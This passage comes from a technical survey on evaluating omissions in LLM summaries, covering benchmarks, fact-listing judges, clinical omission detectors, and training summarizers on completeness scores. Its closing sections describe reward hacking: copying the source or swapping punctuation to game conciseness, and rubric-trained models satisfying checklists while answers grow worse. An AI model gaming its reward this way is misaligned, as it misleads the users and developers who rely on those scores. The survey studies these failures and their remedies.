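| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6% | 47.9% | 405 | 560 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.6% | 50.7% | 543 | 536 |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 50.7% | 960 | 840 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3% | 41.9% | 614 | 779 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5% | 39.8% | 584 | 767 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.2% | 24.1% | 273 | 268 |
| Legal experts | – | – | 470 | 1,339 |

The experts wrote nearly three times as much about the longest cases as about the shortest, while most models wrote only slightly more, or even less. Longer summaries would probably have helped, but on the longest cases GPT-5 had the same recall as Gemini 2.5 Flash despite using over 50% more words.

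GPT-5's results also show why F1 is a poor measure of completeness. From the shortest cases to the longest, its recall fell by 12 points but its precision rose by 16, so its F1 rose from 52.6% to 55.4%.

Part of the decline may come from the cases' age rather than their length. Dou and colleagues couldn't find enough long cases from 2025, so they added 17 older ones. Older cases have had more time to reach a settlement, and settlements were the models' weakest area. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date, but between 0 and 0.12 on three settlement items. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, so these low scores hardly affect a model's average. Only the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 could read the longest cases in full. For the others, including Gemma 3, the researchers cut text from the end of each document.

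### Can a model fill in the checklist from the files?

GAVEL-Ref needs an expert's summary, which takes between one and four hours to write. Dou and colleagues therefore tried extracting the 26 items directly from the case documents in three ways:

- **All at once.** GPT-4.1 received all the documents in chronological order and answered a separate question about each item.
- **In chunks.** A model read 16,000 tokens at a time and kept a running checklist, adding to it or leaving it unchanged after each chunk.
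- **With agents.** Models used tools to search the files, read passages of up to 10,000 tokens and update the checklist. In the best version, 26 agents each looked for one item.

People had marked the checklist items in expert summaries of 40 cases. These are the best F1 scores against their marks:

| What the model reads | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert summary | GPT-5 | 72.2% |
| Case files, all at once | GPT-4.1 | 46.9% |
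| Case files, with agents | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 43.5% |
| Case files, in chunks | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 38.8% |

Reading in chunks found the most information but also added the most that was not in the expert summaries. Once a wrong value was on the checklist, it tended to stay through later chunks. The agents had higher precision and lower recall than the other two methods, and used 36% fewer tokens than GPT-4.1.

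Some of the apparent errors may be correct information that the expert left out. A low score in this test therefore combines reading mistakes with differences about what belongs in a summary, and it doesn't show how well the checklist would work for judging completeness.

In a separate comparison, reading in chunks improved recall by an average of 28.2 points over summaries by the five best commercial models. The gain was 13.9 points for basic information about the case, 36.6 for settlements and 45.9 for related cases. This shows that a model could find much of the missing information, but the comparison favors reading in chunks because summaries, unlike checklists, have a length limit.

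The validation of GAVEL-Ref took 160 hours of human work and is more thorough than most, but it favors GPT-5. Annotators corrected GPT-5's lists of the items in the expert summaries instead of writing their own, so any mistake they overlooked counted in GPT-5's favor. Two annotators' corrected lists agreed at 83.6%, which may also be too high because both annotators started from the same draft.

Models had trouble comparing single values, where they had to decide whether two values were equal, whether one contained the other (and which), or whether they differed. GPT-5 matched the annotators' majority only 57% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did best, at 74%. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, though (a kappa of 0.57). On items with several values, all five models did about as well as people. The annotators were trained undergraduates rather than lawyers, which is reasonable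 for finding facts in a summary written for the public, but their work doesn't test whether the 26 items are the right ones.

### Where in the source the fact appears

Language models often use information from the beginning and end of a long text better than information from the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". In HAMLET, completeness was lower for questions about the middle 60% of a novel, by as much as ten percentage points for details. Larger models scored higher on completeness overall but had nearly the same weakness in the middle.

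Elaraby and Litman found a similar pattern in long Canadian court opinions. Models covered arguments near the beginning and end better, while the human reference summaries did not consistently favor any position. In another of their collections, the human summaries concentrated on much the same positions as the models' summaries. Focusing on the beginning or end is therefore not always a fault, since some authors put the most important information there.

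The bias toward the beginning of a source can be small. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries were to each third of the source. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. Only 4% to 8% of the summaries of product reviews and interviews clearly favored the beginning. However, overall similarity might barely change if a summary left out one important sentence.

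A fact's position in the source matters for the judge as well as for the summarizer. In *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025), models extracted passages from long documents as evidence for their summaries. Every model without extra training neglected the middle of the documents, though human reference summaries drew evenly on the whole text in all but one of the collections. Training on documents with shuffled sections could reduce this bias, but it led to worse evidence and citations than training on unshuffled documents.

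If the summarizer and the model that lists the key facts both neglect the middle of a source, they will tend to leave out the same facts. A summary of the bridge report could omit a warning on page 30 and still score 100%, because the warning isn't on the list either. Extracting facts in chunks helps, since page 30 is then at worst in the middle of a much shorter text. A developer can also test for the problem by plotting where in the source the listed facts come from. If few come from the middle, a person should check that part for missed facts, though there may be none.

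### When the summary still contains the fact elsewhere

Long and dense documents repeat facts, which makes it less clear what counts as an omission. In the clinical notes Fox and colleagues used, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. A doctor might record a finding under "Examination" and mention it again in the assessment. If someone deletes only the first mention, the note still contains the fact, but not in the section where it belongs.

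The benchmark has 57 notes that still contain a full restatement of the deleted fact. The three-stage method's rule, which flags a note if a critical fact is absent, caught none of them. The single-call prompt caught four, or 7%, about the same as its 6.2% false-alarm rate on clean notes. The same prompt caught 53% of the omissions that left no trace and 28% of those that left a fragment. More reasoning didn't help the holistic judges with restated facts, and their paired scores stayed close to 0.5, the level of guessing.

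Under the usual definition of completeness, these judges were right not to answer "absent", because a reader can still infer the fact from the note. Without the 57 notes, the three-stage method's detection rate rises from 24.6% to 30.5% and the single-call prompt's from 36.9% to 44.1%. Restated facts therefore explain only a small part of the omissions the methods missed.

Fox and colleagues reply that the position of a fact matters in a clinical note. In 55 of the 61 notes of this kind that they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A nurse who checks only the allergy section won't see an allergy mentioned only under "Plan". But in 37 of the 61 notes, the fact was still in the assessment and plan, where a doctor reading the whole note would find it. The researchers collected published figures on how well people detect omissions, but none covered restated facts, so it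 is unclear how often clinicians would object to these notes.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the list of key facts should also specify where each fact belongs. If an item reads "The patient is allergic to penicillin", one mention anywhere in the note is enough, but if it reads "The allergy section lists penicillin", a mention under "Plan" doesn't meet it. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section of a note separately, which would catch misplaced facts, but they haven't tested this. Such a check would be worth having alongside the completeness score for a medical record that people search by heading, but it would only add false alarms for a news summary that people read from beginning to end.

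## Do other methods find omissions as well?

Researchers have also tried listing and matching key facts in a single prompt, learning what is important from summaries that people wrote, and detecting a missing fact without searching the summary for it.

### One prompt against longer procedures

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to find which facts from a question's background texts are missing from an answer. Only facts relevant to the question count. Each method produces its own lists of covered and missing facts, and completeness is then scored as usual.

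The entailment method splits the answer and the background texts into single facts and drops the irrelevant ones. A language model then compares the facts in pairs and decides whether one follows from the other. A background fact is covered if it follows from a fact in the answer. With *a* facts in the answer and *b* in the background texts, the method needs 2*ab* + *b*(*b* − 1) comparisons, so ten facts in the answer and 30 in the texts require 1,470.

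In the question-and-answer method, a model writes questions about all the texts, answers each question separately from every text, and compares the answers. For the bridge notice, one question might be how long the closure will last. If the answer from the notice is "ten weeks" and the summary contains no answer, the summary has omitted that fact.

The end-to-end method uses one prompt. The model receives the question, the background texts and the answer, and lists the covered and missing facts directly.

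Dejl and colleagues found no collection of answers with completeness labels, so they adapted two collections of contradictory texts. WikiContradict contains pairs of conflicting Wikipedia passages, and people had labeled whether each of 1,200 answers used information from both passages, one or neither. A method's score matched the label if it was 1 for an answer that used both passages, 0 for an answer that used neither, and anything in between for an answer that used one. Each ConflictBank item contains four synthetic texts, one supporting a true fact and three supporting a false alternative. They used 500 items and checked whether each method scored a sentence stating one version as covering only the texts that agreed with it.

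They ran each method with five open models. The entailment method did worse than the other two with every model on both collections, probably because it compares facts without their context. This table shows how many of the five models did significantly better with each of the other methods:

| Result | WikiContradict | ConflictBank |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt better | 4 | 1 |
| Questions and answers better | 0 | 3 |
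| No significant difference | 1 | 1 |

The single prompt's best average match with the labels was 0.85, with Llama 4, while the question-and-answer method's best was 0.81, with gpt-oss-20b. But the single prompt depended more on the choice of model, as its average results had a standard deviation of 0.044 across the five models, compared with 0.009 for the question-and-answer method. Dejl and colleagues looked at some of gpt-oss-120b's results on ConflictBank and found that the single prompt sometimes failed to match a fact in a long text with the same fact in different words.

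The single prompt also gives less detail. The two longer methods record which facts imply which others, so they can work out the smallest set of additions that would make an answer complete. The question-and-answer method probably divides the texts more finely, which lowers its scores. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, the question-and-answer method gave gpt-oss-120b's answers an average of 0.71, while the single prompt gave them 0.83. Both methods ranked that model first of five and Qwen 2.5 72B last, but the top model's average would reach a pass mark of 0.75 only with the single prompt.

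Matching the labels is a loose test. One WikiContradict question asks whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. One passage says yes and another says no, but the answer gives only the yes. The question-and-answer method correctly listed the "no" as missing, but it also listed facts about Windows 11, which the question doesn't mention. Its score still matched the label because any score between 0 and 1 would have matched.

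The researchers therefore checked the lists themselves for 50 answers, without knowing which method produced each list. The output was fully correct for 88% of the answers with the single prompt, 66% with questions and answers, and 48% with entailment. This is better evidence for the single prompt, though it comes only from WikiContradict, where the passages are short. To save computing time, the researchers had a model summarize the background texts before any method read them. If that step dropped a relevant fact, no method could report it as missing.

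### Does the single prompt make lists unnecessary?

The single prompt tells the model to reason step by step and write out the covered and missing facts, much like the single-call prompt that did well on the clinical notes. These results therefore don't necessarily conflict with those of Fox and colleagues, whose holistic judges missed most omissions in clinical notes. Dejl and colleagues' results suggest that one call can replace several if the model still lists the facts. They didn't test a judge that gives a score without writing a list.

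The task was also easier because a narrow question about two short passages has only a few relevant facts, and the question shows which they are. The omissions were easier to notice too, because the missing information contradicted the answer. A model can find the conflict between "works on Windows Server 2022" and "does not work on Windows Server 2022", but a clinical note that omits a penicillin allergy may contain nothing that conflicts with the transcript.

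Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared judges with and without lists, using a single call for each. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct but incomplete candidate counted as partially supported. One test used 200 ambiguous questions from a collection called ASQA, each with a reference that answers several readings of the question. Half of the 400 candidates were copies of the reference, and the other half contained only the first half of the question's short answers. The table shows how often each judge was right:

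| What the judge lists | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the candidate | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (holistic) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Claims in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Claims in both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Judges that listed the reference's claims beat the holistic judge by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points and used 28–29% more tokens. Judges that listed the candidate's claims did worse than the holistic judge. A judge can confirm every claim in an incomplete answer without checking for missing ones. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers when it listed the candidate's claims, compared with 87% when it listed the reference's. In a smaller test, adding the word "completeness" to the prompt for listing the candidate's claims didn't close the gap with the holistic judge.

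Listing the reference's claims barely helped on QAMPARI, another collection, evidently because each reference there is already a list of short answers. The holistic judge was right at least 99% of the time, and listing the claims used 63–69% more tokens.

The ASQA test suits a judge that lists the reference's claims, because an answer counts as incomplete if it lacks half of them. Zhang also labeled 60 candidates by hand and accepted nine of the ten incomplete ASQA answers as fully supported. One of these answers gave only the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, although the reference also covered its passage. Under Zhang's looser labels, listing the reference's claims came last with all three judges, though only by a few answers.

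On 100 ASQA answers written by language models, the same method accepted only 16–38% of the full answers, depending on the judge and the model that wrote them. Nobody had checked whether those answers were complete, so many of the rejections may be correct. Listing the reference's facts helps a judge notice omissions, but if the list treats every fact as necessary, the judge will also reject answers that many readers would accept.

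### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR* checks for omissions in the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts a patient's stay. It learns what clinicians tend to include. Hospitals have many years of these summaries, along with the notes clinicians had when they wrote them.

The researchers collected notes from 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one medical center, totaling 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labeled the content of each sentence as directly stated in the clinician's summary, indirectly reflected in it, or absent from it. About 6% of sentences were directly stated and 31% indirectly reflected. The researchers then trained a small model to predict, from a sentence and the surrounding record, whether a clinician would include its content directly or indirectly.

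Checking a new summary takes three steps:

1. The trained model scores every sentence in the patient's notes.
2. A program keeps the 100 sentences with the highest scores, after removing exact duplicates.
3. A large language model checks whether the new summary covers each one. Any that it doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

The large model never has to decide what is important, and it checks 100 sentences however long the record is.

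To test the method, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write summaries for 25 admissions. They compared *OmitEHR* with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence. Both used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last step. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each method for every summary and decided which were clinically meaningful omissions:

| Average per summary, out of ten candidates | *OmitEHR* | Language-model pipeline |
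|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

*OmitEHR*'s advantage came from candidates ranked below the first. At least one clinician confirmed the top candidate for 48% of summaries with *OmitEHR* and 52% with the other pipeline. A hospital that wants to show clinicians only one warning per summary therefore has no reason from this test to prefer the trained model.

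Notes often repeat a finding in different words, and the program removes only identical sentences. Several confirmed candidates could therefore concern the same finding, so the figure of 5.64 isn't the number of separate facts that a summary lacked. The clinicians also saw an AI-written explanation of the background to each candidate, which may have influenced them. The review included no sentences that the summary already covered or that were clearly unimportant, so it can't show how often the clinicians would have confirmed a sentence that wasn't an important omission.

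The review also does not show how many omissions the method missed. To find out, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. In a larger test on 750 admissions, the top 100 contained on average only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had labeled as directly or indirectly included. The method never checks the rest, though some of them may repeat facts that are in the top 100. Raising the limit would catch more omissions but cost more and give clinicians more to review.

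The evidence that the trained model judges importance better than GPT-5-mini is mixed. The researchers compared them using AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the chance that an important sentence gets a higher score than an unimportant one. Measured against GPT-5-mini's labels, the trained model scored 0.828 and GPT-5-mini's own importance ratings scored 0.806. On 300 sentences labeled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored higher, at 0.857 compared with 0.820 for the trained model, though the difference could be due to chance. The clinicians' review of omissions is therefore stronger evidence for the method than its ability to predict GPT-5-mini's labels.

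*OmitEHR*'s savings are clearer. It screened a summary in 17.7 seconds for $0.03 with GPT-5-mini doing the coverage checks, and in 19.5 seconds for $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A pipeline that used the same model for both coverage and importance cost 5.6 to 6.7 times as much and took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long. But the pipeline the clinicians reviewed used the cheaper GPT-5-mini to judge importance, so at the paper's prices it cost about $0.26 per summary, twice *OmitEHR*'s $0.13. A pipeline with a stronger model judging importance might find more omissions, but the clinicians didn't review one.

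A hospital also has to pay for the training. Labeling the 5,000 admissions cost $678, which is little for a large hospital. But the method needs thousands of past summaries of the same type, which a team that has just started summarizing a new kind of document doesn't have. And because the key facts depend on the reader, a model trained on discharge summaries may rank sentences badly for a pharmacist or a specialist.

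*CARE* shows that finding nearly all the omissions can mean flagging most of a long document. A language model scores every source sentence for importance and for coverage, and the system flags a sentence if its importance score is high enough and its coverage score is low enough. Before using the system, a hospital sets both thresholds on labeled documents so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of omissions. With a limit of 15%, the system found 89–92% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labeled in five collections. But in the three collections with the longest documents, it flagged 62–72% of all source sentences. In one set of discharge summaries, it flagged about 236 sentences per patient, so a clinician would still have most of the record to read.

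### Changing the source instead of searching the summary

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) looks for omissions by changing a fact in the source and leaving the summary as it is. In one example, a speaker at a meeting about schools says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary includes "nearly three quarters" and another has only "a large share". Changing the source to "nearly one third" makes the first summary inaccurate, so a language model should give it a lower probability. The probability of the vaguer summary should change less.

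The model doesn't write anything in this test. A program gives it the source and the summary, and records the probability of each token in the summary, given the source and the earlier tokens. For a summary *S* with *T* tokens and a source *X*, the average log-likelihood is:

$$\ell(S\mid X)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(s_t\mid X,s_{<t})$$

The program repeats this with *K* altered sources, *X*<sup>(1)</sup> to *X*<sup>(*K*)</sup>, each with a different replacement for the same fact. The omission score is the average drop in log-likelihood with its sign reversed:

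$$\text{omission score}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X^{(k)})\right]$$

Suppose the precise summary has an average log-likelihood of −1.20 with the original source and −1.35 with an altered one. The drop is 0.15, so its omission score is −0.15. If the vaguer summary's average falls from −1.30 to −1.32, its score is −0.02. The vaguer summary has the higher score, which correctly identifies it as the one with the omission.

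Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meetings. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other had lost it through a small, rule-based edit. AUROC here is the chance that a summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than one with it. The table shows the results for four open models. The last column comes from a check on wording, which used one replacement per fact and the 76 pairs with a usable rewording:

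| Model | One replacement | Up to three replacements | Adjusted for harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.624 |

The signal comes from the chosen fact. When the researchers used replacements from other examples, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.55. Deleting an unrelated passage gave about 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while deleting the fact itself worked about as well as replacing it once (0.73 to 0.79). Deletion would be simpler because it doesn't require plausible alternatives.

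But the method also responds to wording. To measure this, the researchers reworded the fact in the source without changing its meaning, then subtracted the effect of the rewording from the effect of a real change. AUROC fell from 0.71–0.78 to about 0.6. In one example, changing "simple" to "complex" in the source affected the summary with the fact more than the one without it, as it should. Changing "simple" to "straightforward" affected the summary without the fact more. Part of the signal probably comes from summaries that reuse the source's words, so the method could wrongly score a fact as missing when the summary states it in different words. This is a serious weakness because good summaries often rephrase their sources.

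Some of the test pairs are also doubtful examples of omission. One edit replaces "titanium" with "lighter alloy", and another replaces "the internet" with "online access", which means nearly the same. An automated check found defects in the construction of 12 of the 80 pairs, though removing them barely changed the results (0.75 to 0.82 with several replacements).

The best of the other methods, a small entailment model given only the summary and the fact, reached 0.640. Several others were the researchers' approximations of published methods, and none used a leading language model to check whether the summary contained the fact. The test therefore doesn't show that measuring likelihoods is better than having a strong judge check this directly. It also covers only short sources, since the models received at most 3,500 characters of each meeting.

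The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to text it didn't write, which not every provider makes available. It can't find an omission by itself, because someone first has to choose the fact and mark where it appears in the source. It could replace FineSurE's alignment step but not the list of key facts. With 38 facts and three replacements for each, it would have to score the summary 115 times, once with the original source and 114 times with altered versions.

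## What happens when completeness scores are used to train summarizers?

Developers can also use completeness scores to train the summarizer. Several models summarize the same source, a judge scores each summary, and training makes the summarizer more likely to write the high-scoring summaries and less likely to write the low-scoring ones.

### Learning from pairs of summaries

Some of the researchers who developed FineSurE have used completeness scores to train summarizers. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) had 13 models summarize 14,000 texts from seven domains. Llama3-70B scored the summaries with FineSurE's method, and a program averaged each summary's scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. The program then paired a "chosen" summary that averaged at least 80% with a "rejected" summary of the same text that averaged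 at least 20 points lower. If three summaries of the bridge notice averaged 85%, 70% and 60%, the first and third would form a pair, but the first and second would be too close.

The researchers used 92,000 such pairs to train the smaller Llama3-8B with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a source *X*, a chosen summary *Y*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected summary *Y*<sup>−</sup>, DPO minimizes this loss:

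$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(Y^+\mid X)}{p_0(Y^+\mid X)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(Y^-\mid X)}{p_0(Y^-\mid X)}\right]\right)$$

Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability of a summary under the model in training, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is its probability under the original model. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the chosen summary gains more probability than the rejected one.

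Song and colleagues also trained models on one quality at a time:

| Pairs chosen by | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness alone | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Completeness alone | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness alone | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Average of all three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Training on completeness alone slightly lowered the other two scores, while training on conciseness alone lowered completeness by nine points. Training on the average raised conciseness by 21 points but completeness by only three. A one-point gain in either raises the average equally, so the model can improve mostly through whichever is easier to raise. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) tried rewarding whichever of four qualities currently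 has the lowest score.

Checking individual facts produced better training pairs than asking for ratings. When Llama3-70B rated the same three qualities from 1 to 5, the trained model's completeness was 58.1%, no better than before training. The ratings were almost always higher for large language models than for older summarizers, which wrote 81% of the rejected summaries. The trained model therefore mostly learned the difference between old and new systems. When FineSurE's scores were used to choose the pairs, older systems wrote only 31% of the rejected summaries.

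Llama3-70B provided the training scores and also judged the results in the table, so the trained model could have learned to exploit Llama3-70B's errors. Song and colleagues therefore had people match key facts to 70 summaries from each model. In this human evaluation, training on the averaged scores raised completeness from 63.6% to 69.7%, conciseness from 78.4% to 95.9% and faithfulness from 90.2% to 98.0%. This is good evidence that the trained model included more of the listed facts, though the annotators didn't judge whether the summaries were more useful.

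A year later, the same group used the scores to revise finished summaries in *ReFeed* (Yun, Oh and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model a source, a summary and FineSurE's verdicts, including the missing key facts, and had it improve the summary. They trained the model on 7,700 worked examples, keeping only those in which the revision improved all three scores. On the UniSumEval summaries, completeness rose from 46.4% to 60.0%, faithfulness from 78.0% to 82.7% and conciseness from 76.4% to 83.4%.

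Surprisingly, an untrained reviser that received feedback only on completeness raised completeness further, to 62.0%, and also improved the other two scores. Summaries that contain less than half of the key facts can evidently gain some without getting worse in other ways. Feedback on conciseness alone again lowered completeness, by 2.2 points.

### Ranking many summaries at once

DPO compares two summaries at a time. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu and colleagues instead rank 15 summaries of the same source by the sum of their completeness and conciseness, with a small adjustment for which of the two the prompt prioritizes. Let *s<sub>k</sub>* be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the summary ranked *k*-th. The ranking loss is:

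$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MR}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j>k}\max\bigl(0,\;s_j-s_k+\lambda(j-k)\bigr)$$

Each term is zero only if the model gives the better summary an average log-probability that is higher by at least λ times the difference in rank between the two summaries. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the model gives the best summary an average log-probability of −1.2 and the second best −1.0. The second best scores higher, and the term is −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

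This loss teaches the model to order summaries that already exist. On its own it often made the model repeat itself when writing new ones. A second loss therefore compares the model's own summary *Ỹ* with the best-scoring candidate *Y*<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MS}}=\max\bigl(0,\;[S(Y_{\text{ref}})-S(\tilde{Y})]\,e^{s(\tilde{Y})}\bigr)$$

*S* is the sum of the two scores. If the model's summary scores lower than the candidate, making that summary less likely reduces the loss. A third loss, *L*<sub>CO</sub>, uses the ratio of completeness to conciseness. It pushes the ratio up when the prompt prioritizes completeness, down when it prioritizes conciseness, and toward 1 when it requests a balance. The total is:

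$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MR}}+\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{MS}}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{CO}}$$

Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1 and trained three small models on 12,000 examples of news, how-to texts and daily conversations from Song and colleagues' collection. The table gives the scores before and after training when the prompt requested a balance. The last two columns come from a second, holistic judge that rated the summaries from 1 to 5:

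| Model | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness | Completeness, second judge | Conciseness, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 70% → 75% | 69% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 3.06 → 3.19 | 3.94 → 3.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% → 71% | 64% → 75% | 85% → 85% | 2.87 → 3.13 | 3.95 → 3.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 73% → 71% | 64% → 74% | 90% → 80% | 3.24 → 2.93 | 3.98 → 3.96 |

By FineSurE's measure, only LLaMA's summaries became more complete, but all three models gained at least ten points in conciseness. The second judge's conciseness scores did not improve. Either the second judge is insensitive to the change, or the models learned to raise FineSurE's score without writing more concisely. Mistral also lost ten points in faithfulness, which was not part of the training score, but the second judge's scores did not show that drop.

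When the prompt prioritized completeness, the reported average completeness scores fell for all three models. Those averages exclude summaries with perfect scores for both qualities, and the share of such summaries rose from 8% to about 20%. If they are included, average completeness rises by about two points for LLaMA, falls by three or four for Qwen, and changes little for Mistral.

Liu and colleagues also had five people choose the more complete of two summaries from the trained LLaMA. These choices matched the prompts' priorities 85% of the time. This shows the prompts work, but nobody compared the trained model with the original.

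The researchers also tried to measure the trade-off between completeness and conciseness directly. Among summaries with at least one FineSurE score above 0.9, the two had a Spearman correlation of −0.85. But this selection creates a negative correlation by itself, because a summary that scores low on one quality is included only if it scores high on the other. Two unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a correlation of about −0.67 after the same selection. Training on one quality at a time gives better evidence of a trade-off.

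### Would a summarizer just copy the source?

Suppose the full notice about Alder Bridge has 20 sentences and 400 words, and each of the eight key facts is in a different sentence. A summarizer that copies the whole notice scores 100% for both completeness and faithfulness. If the reward is completeness alone, copying earns a higher reward than the five-sentence summary from earlier, which scored 75%.

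Adding conciseness to the reward makes the real summary score higher than the copy in this case. Only eight of the 20 copied sentences contain a key fact, so the copy gets 100% for completeness but 40% for conciseness, an average of 70%. The real summary, with 75% and 80%, averages 77.5%. But in a denser notice, where 14 of the 20 sentences contained a key fact, the copy would average 85% and outscore the summary.

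Because the conciseness score depends on punctuation, the summarizer could also replace every full stop with a semicolon. The copy would then be a single sentence containing all eight key facts, and it would score 100% for completeness, conciseness and faithfulness, even though a human would still have to read 400 words.

A penalty on length is harder to evade. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarize an AI agent's past work so that another model can reconstruct hidden parts of it from the summary. Its reward is:

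$$R(S)=Q(S)-\lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

*Q* measures how well the reconstruction matches the original, |*S*| is the summary's length, and *L*<sub>max</sub> is the maximum length allowed. For the bridge notice, let *Q* be the average of completeness and conciseness, λ be 0.5 and the limit be 400 words. The one-sentence copy gets 1 − 0.5, or 0.50. A 60-word summary that averages 77.5% gets 0.775 − 0.075, or 0.70. The developer still has to choose λ carefully, because too large a penalty would reward leaving out important facts.

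Whether training leads to copying seems to depend on the method. Song and colleagues measured the proportion of new wording in each summary. This proportion fell from 0.70 to 0.59 when they trained Llama3-8B to imitate the most complete summaries, and to 0.49 when they trained it to imitate the most concise ones. With DPO on the averaged scores, the proportion was almost unchanged at 0.69. The comparison didn't include DPO on completeness alone, where the incentive to copy is strongest.

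A reward without a conciseness term doesn't always produce bloated text. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The model wrote three notes per conversation, and GPT-4o checked them against a list of facts from the conversation. The reward was the F1 score, which combines recall (here, completeness) and precision (here, faithfulness), so a true but trivial detail didn't lower the reward.

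Training then made a note more likely if its reward was above the average of the three, and less likely if it was below. On new conversations, recall rose from 64.6% to 69.2% and precision from 84.4% to 89.9%. On a separate collection, GPT-5 compared notes from the trained and untrained models and more often preferred the trained model's for both completeness and brevity. This is the closest test of training a summarizer directly on fact-by-fact verdicts, but no clinicians read the notes.

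### Do models learn to satisfy the checklist instead of the reader?

The clearest evidence comes from question answering, where developers now often train models against rubrics, which are weighted checklists written for each question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. They then had three leading models compare answers from before and after training. On medical questions, the judges preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

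Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' content explains this. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for avoiding something. A list of key facts rewards a summary only for what it contains, so a summarizer trained on completeness alone would have the same incentive.

Training with a weak grader can also reward answers that don't fully meet the requirements. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical answers during training, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited items at first and 65% later. GPT-4o-mini's most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a requirement.

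Adding up points can also hide a serious omission. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, yet shortening them by 42% didn't help. Before training, the researchers had tested the reward by editing answers. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

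Their remedy is to group related items and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it. For the bridge notice, one group might be the closing date, the ten weeks, the bus diversion and the ambulance delay. The summary omits the delay, so it would get no credit for that group, and its completeness would fall from 75% to 37.5%. Adding the delay would then raise completeness by 50 points, while adding the deadline for objections would raise it by 12.5. In the medical test, grouping the items and giving each group a condition that can void its credit raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

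Other remedies make the checklist harder to exploit:

- **Changing the items.** Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignore a random 30–50% of the items at each training step. On science questions, this raised a stronger judge's score late in training from 50.4% to about 57%, but the score still fell well below its earlier peak. The method may help less with key facts, which differ for every source, because it works against shortcuts that satisfy the same general items everywhere.
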